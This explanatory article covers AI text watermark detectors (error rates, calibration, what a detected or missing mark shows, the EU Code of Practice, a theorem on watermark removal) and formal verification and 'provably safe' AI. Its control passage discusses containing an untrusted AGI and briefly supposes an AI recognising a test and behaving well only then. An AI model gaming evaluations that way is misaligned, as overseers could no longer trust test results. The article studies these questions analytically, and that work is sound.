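$$\Pr_{\xi}\left[\mathrm{FPR}(\xi)>\frac{\alpha}{2}\right]\le\frac{\alpha^2/4}{\alpha/2}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

For a target of 1%, the cutoff becomes 0.0025%. At most one key in 200 can then have a false positive rate above 0.5% on a given kind of text. This bound doesn't depend on calibration data, so it still holds when the texts change, provided the original p-values are valid for every text. In the experiments, no key of any of these watermarks was bad at the new cutoff, even on Python code. But the guarantee is still about the random draw of keys, so a company could draw a key whose rate is above 0.5%.

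The stricter cutoff makes the detector miss more marked texts, especially short ones. In the green-list example, a 200-token text now needs about 130 green tokens to be flagged, up from 117. If a watermark makes 60% of tokens green, the detector catches about 10% of marked texts of that length, down from 69%. At 1,000 tokens, the rate falls only from nearly 100% to 99%. Dao and colleagues found the same pattern in real watermarks. At 1,000 tokens, detection stayed at 99.9% for their version of textGrain, but fell from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID's simple detector and from 99.4% to 89.4% for GaussMark. The losses were larger on shorter passages.

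They prove that no looser cutoff would work for every possible scheme, but a particular scheme may not need one this strict. Gloaguen and colleagues, who had suggested the same correction, found that some of their agents' watermarks were provably sound for nearly all keys but overly cautious. When they loosened the best of these until it passed their tests but was no longer provably sound, its detection rate on paraphrased watermarked texts rose by 13 to 15 percentage points.

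The correction can't fix SynthID's Bayesian detector, whose p-values are valid only if exchangeability holds. With $n$ calibration texts, a calibrated p-value also can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so a cutoff of 0.0025% would require about 40,000 calibration texts for each key.

### What is known about the deployed detectors

None of these experiments measured the error rate of a company's own detector. OpenAI's is not public, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt it from the technical report. They suspect that Google uses a form of the Bayesian detector, because the original SynthID paper focuses on it, but they can't confirm it. They also trained that detector once, used it for every key, and set its cutoff using a single collection of web text. Google may calibrate on a broader mixture, or treat code separately. The paper's abstract names the three companies without these caveats, which appear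 in the body.

The companies' own claims are cautious but incomplete. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) calls watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. The target is the rate that the detector's cutoff should produce, and the rate measured on real human texts could differ. Anthropic explains in its August article that detection works poorly on short samples, but gives no false positive rate.

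Both companies limit who can use their detectors. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and cites the risk of false positives as a reason for keeping the tool off the public web, as Rijo reports. Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. These limits should prevent some careless accusations, but they also mean that only approved users can measure the false positive rate for the key in use, by submitting several thousand texts known to be written by humans. OpenAI's plan to publish the textGrain code would let anyone check the method, but people without access to OpenAI's key or detector still couldn't measure the rate for that key.

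### How many flags are right

A watermark detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, but more than 1% of its flags can be wrong. Suppose it checks 10,000 texts, of which 500 are watermarked, and finds 99% of the watermarked ones. It correctly flags 495 texts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 unmarked texts, which is 95. Of its 590 flags, about 84% are correct.

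In general, if a share $m$ of texts are marked, the detector finds a share $d$ of those, and its false positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{m\,d}{m\,d+(1-m)f}$$

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 495 | about 48 | 91% |
| 1% | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| 1.5% | 495 | about 143 | 78% |
| 10% | 495 | 950 | 34% |
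| 33% | 495 | 3,135 | 14% |

A key with a false positive rate of 1.5%, slightly bad by the standard of Dao and colleagues, modestly changes the share of flags that are wrong. At 33%, close to the Bayesian detector's average on Python code, about six flags in seven are wrong, although the detector still finds 99% of the marked texts.

The share of flags that are right depends as much on how many texts are marked as on the false positive rate. If half of the texts are marked, 99% of flags are right at a false positive rate of 1%, and 75% are right even at 33%. Anthropic describes its key as a way to answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" Readers can't work that out from the false positive rate alone, because a flag is more likely to be right in a folder of suspicious essays than in a random sample of the whole class.

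A second flag may also add less evidence than it seems to. If errors were independent, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag both of a programmer's two files only once in 10,000 cases. But a detector with a fixed key scores the same licence notice the same way every time, so if a notice that appears in both files helped cause the first false flag, a second one is more likely.

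## What a detected or missing watermark shows about a text

A detector may correctly find Claude's watermark in an essay that a student wrote in Polish and asked Claude to translate. The mark would be as strong as if Claude had composed the whole essay, so the university couldn't determine from the watermark who wrote it.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make the output of their AI systems detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". The law allows the same mark on text that a system wrote and text that it altered. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) explain in *Watermarking* that the duty doesn't apply to systems that help with standard editing and don't substantially change what the user supplied. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to make older systems comply.

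### Anthropic's summary and its later answers

Anthropic announced the details of Claude's watermark on 14 August. The first paragraph of its article accurately describes the watermark as a way to determine how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text. The article then summarizes six points: watermarking has no practical impact on quality, readers can't notice it, it adds no hidden characters, it costs nothing extra, nobody can trace it to a person or a chat, and other companies will do the same. None of these points covers what to conclude from a detector's result.

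Much further down, Anthropic explains that a watermark shows only that Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point", and that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A missing watermark doesn't confirm that a person wrote the text, and Anthropic's key can't show whether another company's model did.

The strength of the mark depends on how many words Claude chose. Claude chooses every word of a translation, but when it proofreads a text it may make only a few corrections, which Anthropic says might be too few to register. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that communications teams who use Claude to "clean up, translate, or format" a press release could stamp it with an AI signature. The warning is right about translation but probably too strong for a light clean-up.

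The green-list detector from the previous section, set to a false positive rate of 1%, flags a 400-token text if at least 224 of its tokens are green. An unmarked press release of that length contains about 200. If Claude replaces 20 tokens, all with green ones, the average rises only to 210, and the detector would flag about one such release in twelve. Claude's watermark works differently, and "proofreading" can mean anything from moving commas to rewriting paragraphs, so the true rate, which nobody outside Anthropic has published, could be lower or much higher.

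Delbianco and colleagues describe a detector as testing between two hypotheses. The first is that the text contains a particular company's active watermark, under a stated configuration. The second covers everything else, including human writing, other models' output, the same company's unmarked output and text that has lost its mark. Neither hypothesis means the same as "an AI wrote this" or "a person wrote this".

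### How little a missing mark can show

A text can lack a watermark for many ordinary reasons. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* mentions short passages, heavy editing and text from models that did not yet support watermarking. By early December the page listed 19 models that did, but warned that six older ones may not carry the mark reliably under some non-default settings. Rijo reports that OpenAI chose not to watermark ChatGPT's text by default outside the EU, and that customers who build on its models have to switch the watermark on themselves.

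Readers can use OpenAI's published detection rates to calculate how much a negative result lowers the probability that ChatGPT wrote a text. Suppose someone checks 1,000 psychology passages of 200 tokens each, half of them watermarked by ChatGPT and half written by people. At a detection rate of 80%, the detector misses 100 of ChatGPT's passages. It also leaves about 495 of the human ones unflagged, so 17% of the unflagged passages come from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. At that rate, the detector would miss 415 passages, and ChatGPT would have written 46% of the unflagged ones, only slightly less than its 50% share of all the passages. If some of the unmarked half came from other AI models, the detector would leave those unflagged too.

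A missing watermark can be good evidence that a particular model did not produce a long text word for word, if we know that the model's watermark was on and that nobody has edited the text since. In tests by Dao and colleagues, SynthID's simple detector found 97.8% of marked texts of 1,000 tokens. If someone thinks a long text is equally likely to be unmarked or to have come from a model using SynthID, a negative result could lower their estimate that the model produced it from 50% to about 2%.

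### Evidence about a method and evidence about a product

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) argue in *Watermarks Without Verification* that much of the public dispute over Claude's watermark confuses a published method with a company's deployment of it. Anyone can test SynthID-Text on an open model, but outsiders can't check how strong Claude's version is, whether the watermark switches off for highly predictable text, or how Anthropic manages the keys.

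Anthropic supports its claim of unchanged quality with internal tests, for which it gives no figures, and with Google's tests on Gemini. In the largest of Google's tests, users rated nearly 20 million responses and showed no preference between marked and unmarked ones. This is good evidence about Gemini and encouraging evidence about the method. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the comparison itself, published only totals, and used a version of the watermark designed to leave the probabilities for any single response unchanged. That guarantee applies only to single responses. With one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike than they would otherwise be.

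Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims by what it would take to settle them. The table gives the main ones.

| Claim | For the published method | For Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark doesn't reduce quality | anyone can test it on open models | needs Claude's outputs with and without the watermark |
| It adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | – | anyone can check |
| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | anyone can test it on open models | needs a detector that reports a score |
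| It rarely flags human writing that Claude has edited | – | needs a detector that reports a score |
| Nobody can trace it to a user | the published method stores nothing about users | needs an independent audit of the keys |

The claim in the last row is the hardest to verify. If a company gave each customer a separate key, it could identify the source of a text by checking which key matched, without putting anything extra into the text. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company used separate keys or a shared one. Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or the key identifies users. Its critics can't show otherwise, and releasing more text wouldn't prove the claim.

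People can look for hidden characters and count tokens in Claude's real output, and what they have found so far is consistent with Anthropic's assurances. Nemecek and colleagues include this exception in their own table, so their abstract goes slightly too far in arguing that neither the users' objections nor the company's assurances "can currently be verified".

The objections also contradicted one another, with some users calling the watermark useless because anyone could remove it and others calling it inescapable. Tests of the method support neither position. Marks largely survive light editing, but paraphrasing and translation greatly weaken them. More than ten thousand people bookmarked a supposed removal tool within a week of the announcement, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

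To settle such disputes, Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matched outputs and scored detectors, and disclose their configurations. They also call for accredited auditors, a shared test protocol and a common way to query every company's detector, none of which a single company could supply.

### Measurements on prose and code

Nemecek and colleagues couldn't switch off Claude's watermark, so they ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 500 prompts, a model wrote one response with the watermark and one without, both from the same random seed. It then wrote a second response without the watermark from a different seed, to show how much two unwatermarked responses differ.

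The watermark affected prose no more than a new random seed did. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, fell by 0.3% on both models, while changing the seed on Llama raised it by 1.5%. A language model that compared unlabeled responses chose the watermarked ones 50.1% and 51.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything from 45% to 55% as equivalent.

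The researchers tested code generation on 364 programming problems, with ten programs generated for each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%. The paper's introduction describes the loss as "at most three points", but the estimated loss on Llama is 3.1 points, and its confidence interval extends just past five points, the limit the researchers had set for equivalence. The loss on Llama could be negligible or large enough to matter to a programmer.

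The detector could barely tell watermarked programs from unmarked ones. It scored 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other, where guessing scores 0.5. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, and few were long enough to contain much evidence. The detector did better on prose, but at a false positive rate of 1% it still found only 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and under 60% of 400-token ones.

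Users had complained that watermarking would make Claude's code worse. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the bigger problem with this method is that the company may be unable to detect the code it has to make detectable. Their evidence doesn't establish this for Claude, whose settings could make the watermark stronger or weaker than the one they tested. They tested only English prompts and used a language model, not people, to judge quality.

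### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Mathematicians have also proved a result about watermarks that sounds fatal to the whole idea. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without significantly reducing the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

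1. The attacker can judge how good a response is, at least up to the standard of the model that wrote it.
2. The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good responses.

Let $Q(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Under these assumptions, an attacker who has a marked response $y$ can efficiently find another response $y'$ such that

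$$Q(x,y')\ge Q(x,y)$$

and the detector very probably won't flag $y'$. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of which watermark the company uses.

Watermarks can be removed partly because companies promise a low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt, so someone who can move from one good answer to another will probably reach one that it doesn't flag. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two assumptions behind this attack already hold in several settings and will become easier to satisfy as models improve. In experiments, they removed five existing watermarks, three from text and two from images, with only a minor loss of quality.

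The theorem covers less than the word "impossible" suggests. It requires $y'$ to be as good as $y$, not to mean the same thing. That is enough for a student who needs any essay that would earn the same grade, but it may be useless to someone who needs to keep a particular text. The theorem also concerns removal, so it gives a reason to distrust a missing mark but not a detected one.

Watermarks can still be useful despite the proof, which doesn't apply to a student who hands in a chatbot's essay unchanged. Zhang and colleagues write that weak watermarks, which resist only specified kinds of change, can help keep generated text out of training data, trace exact copies, and make cheating or misinformation harder, but won't stop a determined attacker.

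Even careful researchers drop some of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues say early in their paper that they will omit the word "strong" after that, so a sentence quoted from a later page may seem to cover every watermark. Delbianco and colleagues leave the two assumptions out of their abstract, which states that strong watermarking "is impossible against adaptive removal". They include the assumptions in the body of the paper, where they also explain that the theorem does not make every deployed watermark useless. Nemecek and colleagues similarly think the theorem counts against the claim that Claude's watermark is inescapable but doesn't show that it is easy to remove.

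### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 50 demands solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves a company plenty of room. The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). It is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) makes clear, and about 190 organisations have signed it. For text, companies that sign the part on marking and detection agree to do the following:

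- Watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. The Code concedes that the watermark may be less reliable at this length than in very long texts.
- Provide a detector. Companies may restrict a text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because it may produce "misleading or low-confidence results". They have to lift the restriction once better detectors become standard.
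- State, where technically feasible, whether a result comes from a watermark, from metadata attached to a file, or from some other analysis.
- Measure error rates on content of varied length, size, diversity and meaning, including content that their own system did not produce.
- Make their detectors work with other companies' systems by 2 February 2027.

The requirement to vary the test material addresses the failure that Dao and colleagues found, where a detector calibrated on web pages wrongly flagged a third of Python files. But the Code gives no figures for the "low error rates" and "high level of reliability" it calls for, and it allows companies to use their own benchmarks until the EU recognises common ones. One company's detector could find 80% of 200-token passages and another's 39%, even if both companies watermark everything the Code requires.

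Under the Code, a solution is effective when people can access a detection result and understand what it means. This test is sensible because detection results are so easy to misread, but it has no numerical measure, and the studies that would show whether people understand the results are optional.

Readers could easily mistake the threshold of 200 tokens for the length at which detection becomes dependable. Delbianco and colleagues warn that a text of about this length may be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. In their model, each piece of evidence depends on one token and the $h$ tokens before it. If an editor replaces a random share $\delta$ of the tokens, the watermark's average signal shrinks to

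$$(1-\delta)^{h+1}$$

of its original strength. The length needed for the same confidence grows with the inverse square of that figure. With $h=4$, as in SynthID-Text, and one token in ten replaced, the signal falls to 0.59 of its original strength, so the detector needs almost three times as much text. The edited 200 tokens provide about as much evidence as 70 unedited ones. Real editors don't choose words at random, so this is only a rough guide. Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors should also be able to report an inconclusive result.

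The Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", although the European Commission's web page about the signatories describes the Code as a "legally certain pathway to guarantee and demonstrate compliance". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so following it is the easiest approach for a company to defend, but a regulator could still find that the company's watermark falls short of Article 50.

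### How released detectors word their results

The detector that Anthropic promised in August was still in private preview in early December. According to the help page, a positive result indicates that the content "may have been generated or processed by Claude", and a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". Approved researchers could now measure how often the detector flags human writing that Claude has edited, which was impossible when Nemecek and colleagues wrote. These researchers would still lack matched outputs from Claude with and without the watermark.

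OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and nothing about the user or the conversation. OpenAI's October statement includes a section on what a text watermark doesn't show.

On 6 October Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in, but only for images, video and audio. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and gives one of two results. "Watermark detected" means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the detector found no confident signal, which Google notes doesn't entirely rule out AI. Google also describes the site as "not a general AI detector" and advises people to look for other evidence before making a decision.

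Google's explanation gives no error rates. DeepMind researchers had earlier reported that they could detect one version of the image watermark, made for partner companies, 99.72% of the time after the worst alterations they tested, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Rijo points out that this figure doesn't measure the public site's performance.

Press coverage shortened Google's wording almost immediately. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) says in its opening summary that readers can use the site to check whether a photo "was generated by AI", and it says that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" this. Later it refers, more accurately, to files "created or edited with AI". A real holiday photograph can also return "Watermark detected" if someone used one of these companies' tools to remove a stranger from it.

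## Formal proofs and systems called provably safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must do. The proof covers every input that the specification allows, so a verified program, unlike a watermark detector, has no error rate. Engineers have verified chips, operating systems and cryptographic code, and some researchers hope to do the same for advanced AI. Critics doubt that anyone can write a specification of "safe", or describe the world in which an AI system acts accurately enough.

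### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers. An obvious specification is that the output is always in ascending order, but a program that returns an empty list every time meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. With that added, the theorem has the form

$$H \text{ and } E \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{for every input } x,\ P(x) \text{ meets the specification}$$

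where $P(x)$ is what the program does with $x$, $H$ is a model of the hardware, and $E$ is a model of the environment, such as the operating system.

In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic, so readers can trust the proof without trusting its author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid step and the model can try again.

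The checker doesn't verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many with machine-checked files. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 such files did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. The proof in one of those files can be correct without supporting the paper's claim.

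Bugs can also be in code that a proof assumes is correct. *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes) describes how ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a data compression program. Someone then used Claude to attack it with unusual inputs. In 105 million runs, the attack found no memory errors in the application code, according to a result quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason, 2026). It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

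### The VIPER microprocessor

In 1991, a British judge nearly had to decide in a lawsuit what counts as a proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who followed the case, describes it in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). The dispute concerned VIPER, a microprocessor that researchers at a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern designed in the 1980s for uses in which a fault could kill people. They kept the design simple so that mathematicians could reason about it, and promotional material presented the design as proven correct.

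The proof was supposed to connect four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the one before:

1. a specification of what each instruction should do
2. a model of the main steps by which the chip carries out an instruction
3. a model of its components and the connections between them
4. the circuit of logic gates from which a manufacturer could make it

Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof assistant to show that the second description matched the first. Cohn also proved part of the link from the second to the third, but only part. The laboratory relied largely on its own checks and simulations for the link to the gates. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt reviewed the work for NASA and concluded that the designers had checked VIPER extensively by ordinary engineering methods, but that nobody had formally verified the whole design.

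Cohn had already warned against overreading the work. A proof can relate two formal descriptions, but it cannot cover the designers' intentions or the physical chip, because neither is a formal description. Even a complete proof would have reached only as far as the gate-level design, so it could not have ruled out a manufacturing fault.

Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER technology, sued the ministry in the High Court. It argued, among other things, that the ministry had misrepresented the proof, and the ministry contested the claim. Charter went into liquidation before the court could hear the case, so there was no ruling.

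MacKenzie was interested in the argument over the word "proof", which the court never heard. The critics meant a complete formal deduction that a machine could check. Most mathematicians use the word for any argument that convinces other specialists, and by that standard the laboratory's mixture of deduction and exhaustive checking had a better claim to be called a proof. A customer who bought the chip for a railway signal would not have known which meaning the seller intended. The wording therefore hid a gap in the evidence, whereas in cryptography's dispute over "provable security" the proofs were usually complete and the disagreement was about their relevance.

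### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Verifying most software used to take too much work to be practical. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-verification company, announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. The work took a few weeks, but the theorems were much less demanding than seL4's.

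Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. They turned the expected result of each test into a theorem that the test program exits normally for every input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. A proof covers them by reasoning about the code. For instance, if a program checks that a message fits into the available memory before copying it, the copy can't overflow, whatever the message contains.

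Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and the Rocq checker confirmed them. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

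EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the clearest account of the conditions:

| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs, built from 123 libraries | an application that calls a library in some other way |
| Property | no crash, memory error or failed internal check | a wrong answer |
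| Inputs | anything under 64 MB | a 70 MB file |
| Computer | a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory | the same library on a laptop with an Intel chip |

The easiest condition to overlook is which property was proved. An image library could satisfy all of its theorems and still turn every photograph into a black rectangle. The version matters too, because Claude patched some of the code along the way, and a proof about the patched library doesn't protect anyone still running the old one.

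Some proofs in the same project went further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard for that format, which is much closer to what people mean by "correct". It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows the language's rules. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and real Python, and 99.95% gave the same result. The roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. This testing was sensible because a proof can compare an interpreter only with a formal account of Python, and someone still has to check that account against Python itself.

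Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes its theorems accurately but makes it easy to conclude more than they prove. It opens by saying that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs" and that formal verification could provide this guarantee. Its summary line is more exact, referring to "security properties in the compiled code" of the libraries, and a separate chapter near the end covers limitations. Someone who read only the opening and the number 123 would probably conclude that 123 libraries are now free of bugs.

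Press headlines varied in whether they included the property and the unit. Smith (2026) wrote in the full headline of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs "Verify 123 Open Source Libraries". EconoTimes included both the property and the unit in a headline of about the same length, so lack of space does not explain why other outlets left them out.

These theorems are about ordinary programs, not Claude. A model that can prove a library won't crash may still give dangerous advice.

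The work also doesn't show how much of the gap between the model and a real computer other teams can close. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a whole Linux process on an x86 processor, the family used in most laptops and servers and harder to model than RISC-V. Like Claude's proofs, this proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs, but it still depends on the model of the processor being correct.

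### The case for provable safety

Easily produced proofs were the missing part of a plan that the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published three years earlier. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the premise that people may soon have to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans across most tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that testing and training are not enough to control such a system, because it could find any weakness that the testers missed. But however intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore accept a design from an AI system they distrust if the design came with a proof.

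They consider the inner workings of today's neural networks too messy to prove things about, so they propose having a network discover useful knowledge and AI tools turn that knowledge into ordinary code with a proof attached. Special hardware would run only code with a valid proof. In their example of a terrorist group trying to make a virus, the chips would not run an uncertified design program and the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at several points.

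This is a strong argument about trust, and it was also right about where the technology was heading. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it the two really hard steps, and predicted that AI would soon take them over. In the work on the 123 libraries, AI did much of the proving. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

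The paper's wording is less careful than its argument. The abstract calls proof the only path that "guarantees" safe, controlled AGI, which is nearly true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. The subtitle omits "guarantees" and calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI", which would require showing that every other method fails. The paper also says it would be "provably physically impossible" for a system governed by such hardware to break the rules. A proof about a circuit diagram can't establish this, for the reason Cohn gave about VIPER.

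*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a joint paper by 17 researchers including Tegmark and Omohundro, states the conditions more explicitly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system by three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
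- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres a second and can brake to a halt in one second, covering 1 metre. Its specification is that it never touches a person while moving. The world model includes the assumption that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres a second. Someone walking towards the robot covers at most 1.5 metres while it brakes, so a verifier can prove that the robot meets the specification if it brakes as soon as anyone comes within 2.5 metres.

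If a worker runs at 5 metres a second, the robot needs 6 metres to stop in time and will hit them while still moving. The proof is still valid because the world model excluded runners. Engineers could instead assume a top speed of 10 metres a second, which covers nearly everybody, but the robot would then have to stop whenever anyone came within 11 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such cautious assumptions where feasible, but in a busy warehouse they may make the robot useless. The specification also doesn't cover falling boxes, so no assumption about speed would protect workers from them.

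In the framework, a guarantee can be an outright proof, an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable only with more computing time. The estimate could be wrong when somebody has to act on it, so "guaranteed" covers results of very different strength.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best argument is that testing depends on assumptions too. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they say, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion has about 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take three million miles without a failure. Both figures assume that driving conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they learn that the car always gives way. An AI system that recognises a test could also behave well only during the test. In a world model, such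 assumptions are at least written down, so others can challenge them.

Their historical example supports a weaker conclusion, that a theory of how AI systems work is well worth having. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. But engineers achieved that reduction with calculations, safety margins and inspections, without machine-checked proofs that bridges stay up.

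### Disputes over the model and the specification

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in a 2024 forum post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs concern symbols, and they apply to the physical world only as far as a model of it is accurate. Dickson argued that no adequate model exists for the threats that matter most. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless, for example, would require a model of its effects on the human body, which is far beyond current biology. People would also have to keep inspecting the hardware, because a proof about a machine no longer applies once somebody has tampered with it.

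Nora Ammann, one of the 17 researchers, answered Dickson and other critics in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agreed that the guarantees are relative to a model but denied that the model has to be perfect. Ammann argued that it has to be good enough for a particular use and that people have to be able to examine it.

This reply works much better for some uses than for others. A DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list, and engineers who knew no biology could prove that its software follows this rule. Biologists would still have to judge whether the approved sequences are harmless, because the proof would not show that. The machine would also be of little use to a researcher who wanted to make something new.

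Specifications that look simple can miss what people care about. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in would not violate the specification. For harder cases such as "never harm a human", Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are difficult to define formally. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, and setting acceptable levels of risk through public deliberation.

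Once both sides read "guarantee" as "guarantee relative to a world model", they agree about the logic. Their remaining disagreement is easier to see if we add up the ways in which harm could still occur. Let $\delta$ be the verifier's limit on the chance of breaking the specification. Then

$$\Pr[\text{harm}]\;\le\;\delta+\Pr[\text{the world model is wrong}]+\Pr[\text{the specification misses the harm}]$$

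If $\delta$ is one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the limit on the probability of harm is at least 1%, and a better proof would barely reduce it. Supporters expect to make the last two terms small by choosing narrow tasks, making cautious assumptions and checking several world models at once. Critics think that for an AI system acting freely in the world, these terms are large and nobody can estimate them.

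So far the evidence supports each side for different kinds of system. Verification works well for software, where engineers can write down how a processor behaves and the specification may already exist as a test or a published standard. No comparable result exists for a system that persuades people or designs medicines. Making proofs easier to produce reduces only $\delta$ and the effort needed to achieve it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work in the industry, agree in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Their employer sells help with those tasks, but the 38 mathematics files with the wrong theorem suggest that they are right.

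### Impossibility theorems and safety-critical AI

People also overread proofs that something can't be done. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents a series of theorems about the difficulty of making AI safe and concludes that no AI system can be safety-critical, since the set of such systems is "necessarily the empty set". This conclusion would apply to the warehouse robot as well as to AGI.

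Part of this conclusion comes from an unusual definition. Engineers normally call a system safety-critical if its failure could kill or seriously injure people, so even a badly designed radiotherapy machine counts. Yao reserves the term for systems whose possible failures somebody has listed in full, and defines AI by its use on tasks where such a list is impossible. These two definitions rule out safety-critical AI without any theorem. Aviation would not qualify by the same standard, because nobody listed all the failures behind its fatal crashes in advance. Yet Yao calls aviation humanity's best safety-critical system and notes that it became safe through a century of learning from those crashes.

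Yao calls a system's rule for turning inputs into outputs a policy. The central theorem is that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is "coNP-complete". The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables is true in all $2^n$ cases. For each formula, Yao builds a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. A method that could quickly verify every policy could therefore quickly solve this problem for every formula, which most experts believe is impossible.

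This rules out any single fast method that works for all policies, but it doesn't show that any particular policy is hard to verify. A policy that always switches the machine off is obviously safe, and the rule for the warehouse robot takes a few lines of arithmetic to check. Developers can choose to use only designs they are able to verify. There is a precedent in software, where no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will crash, yet Claude proved that 239 test programs won't. It failed to prove this for others, and nobody has to treat those as verified.

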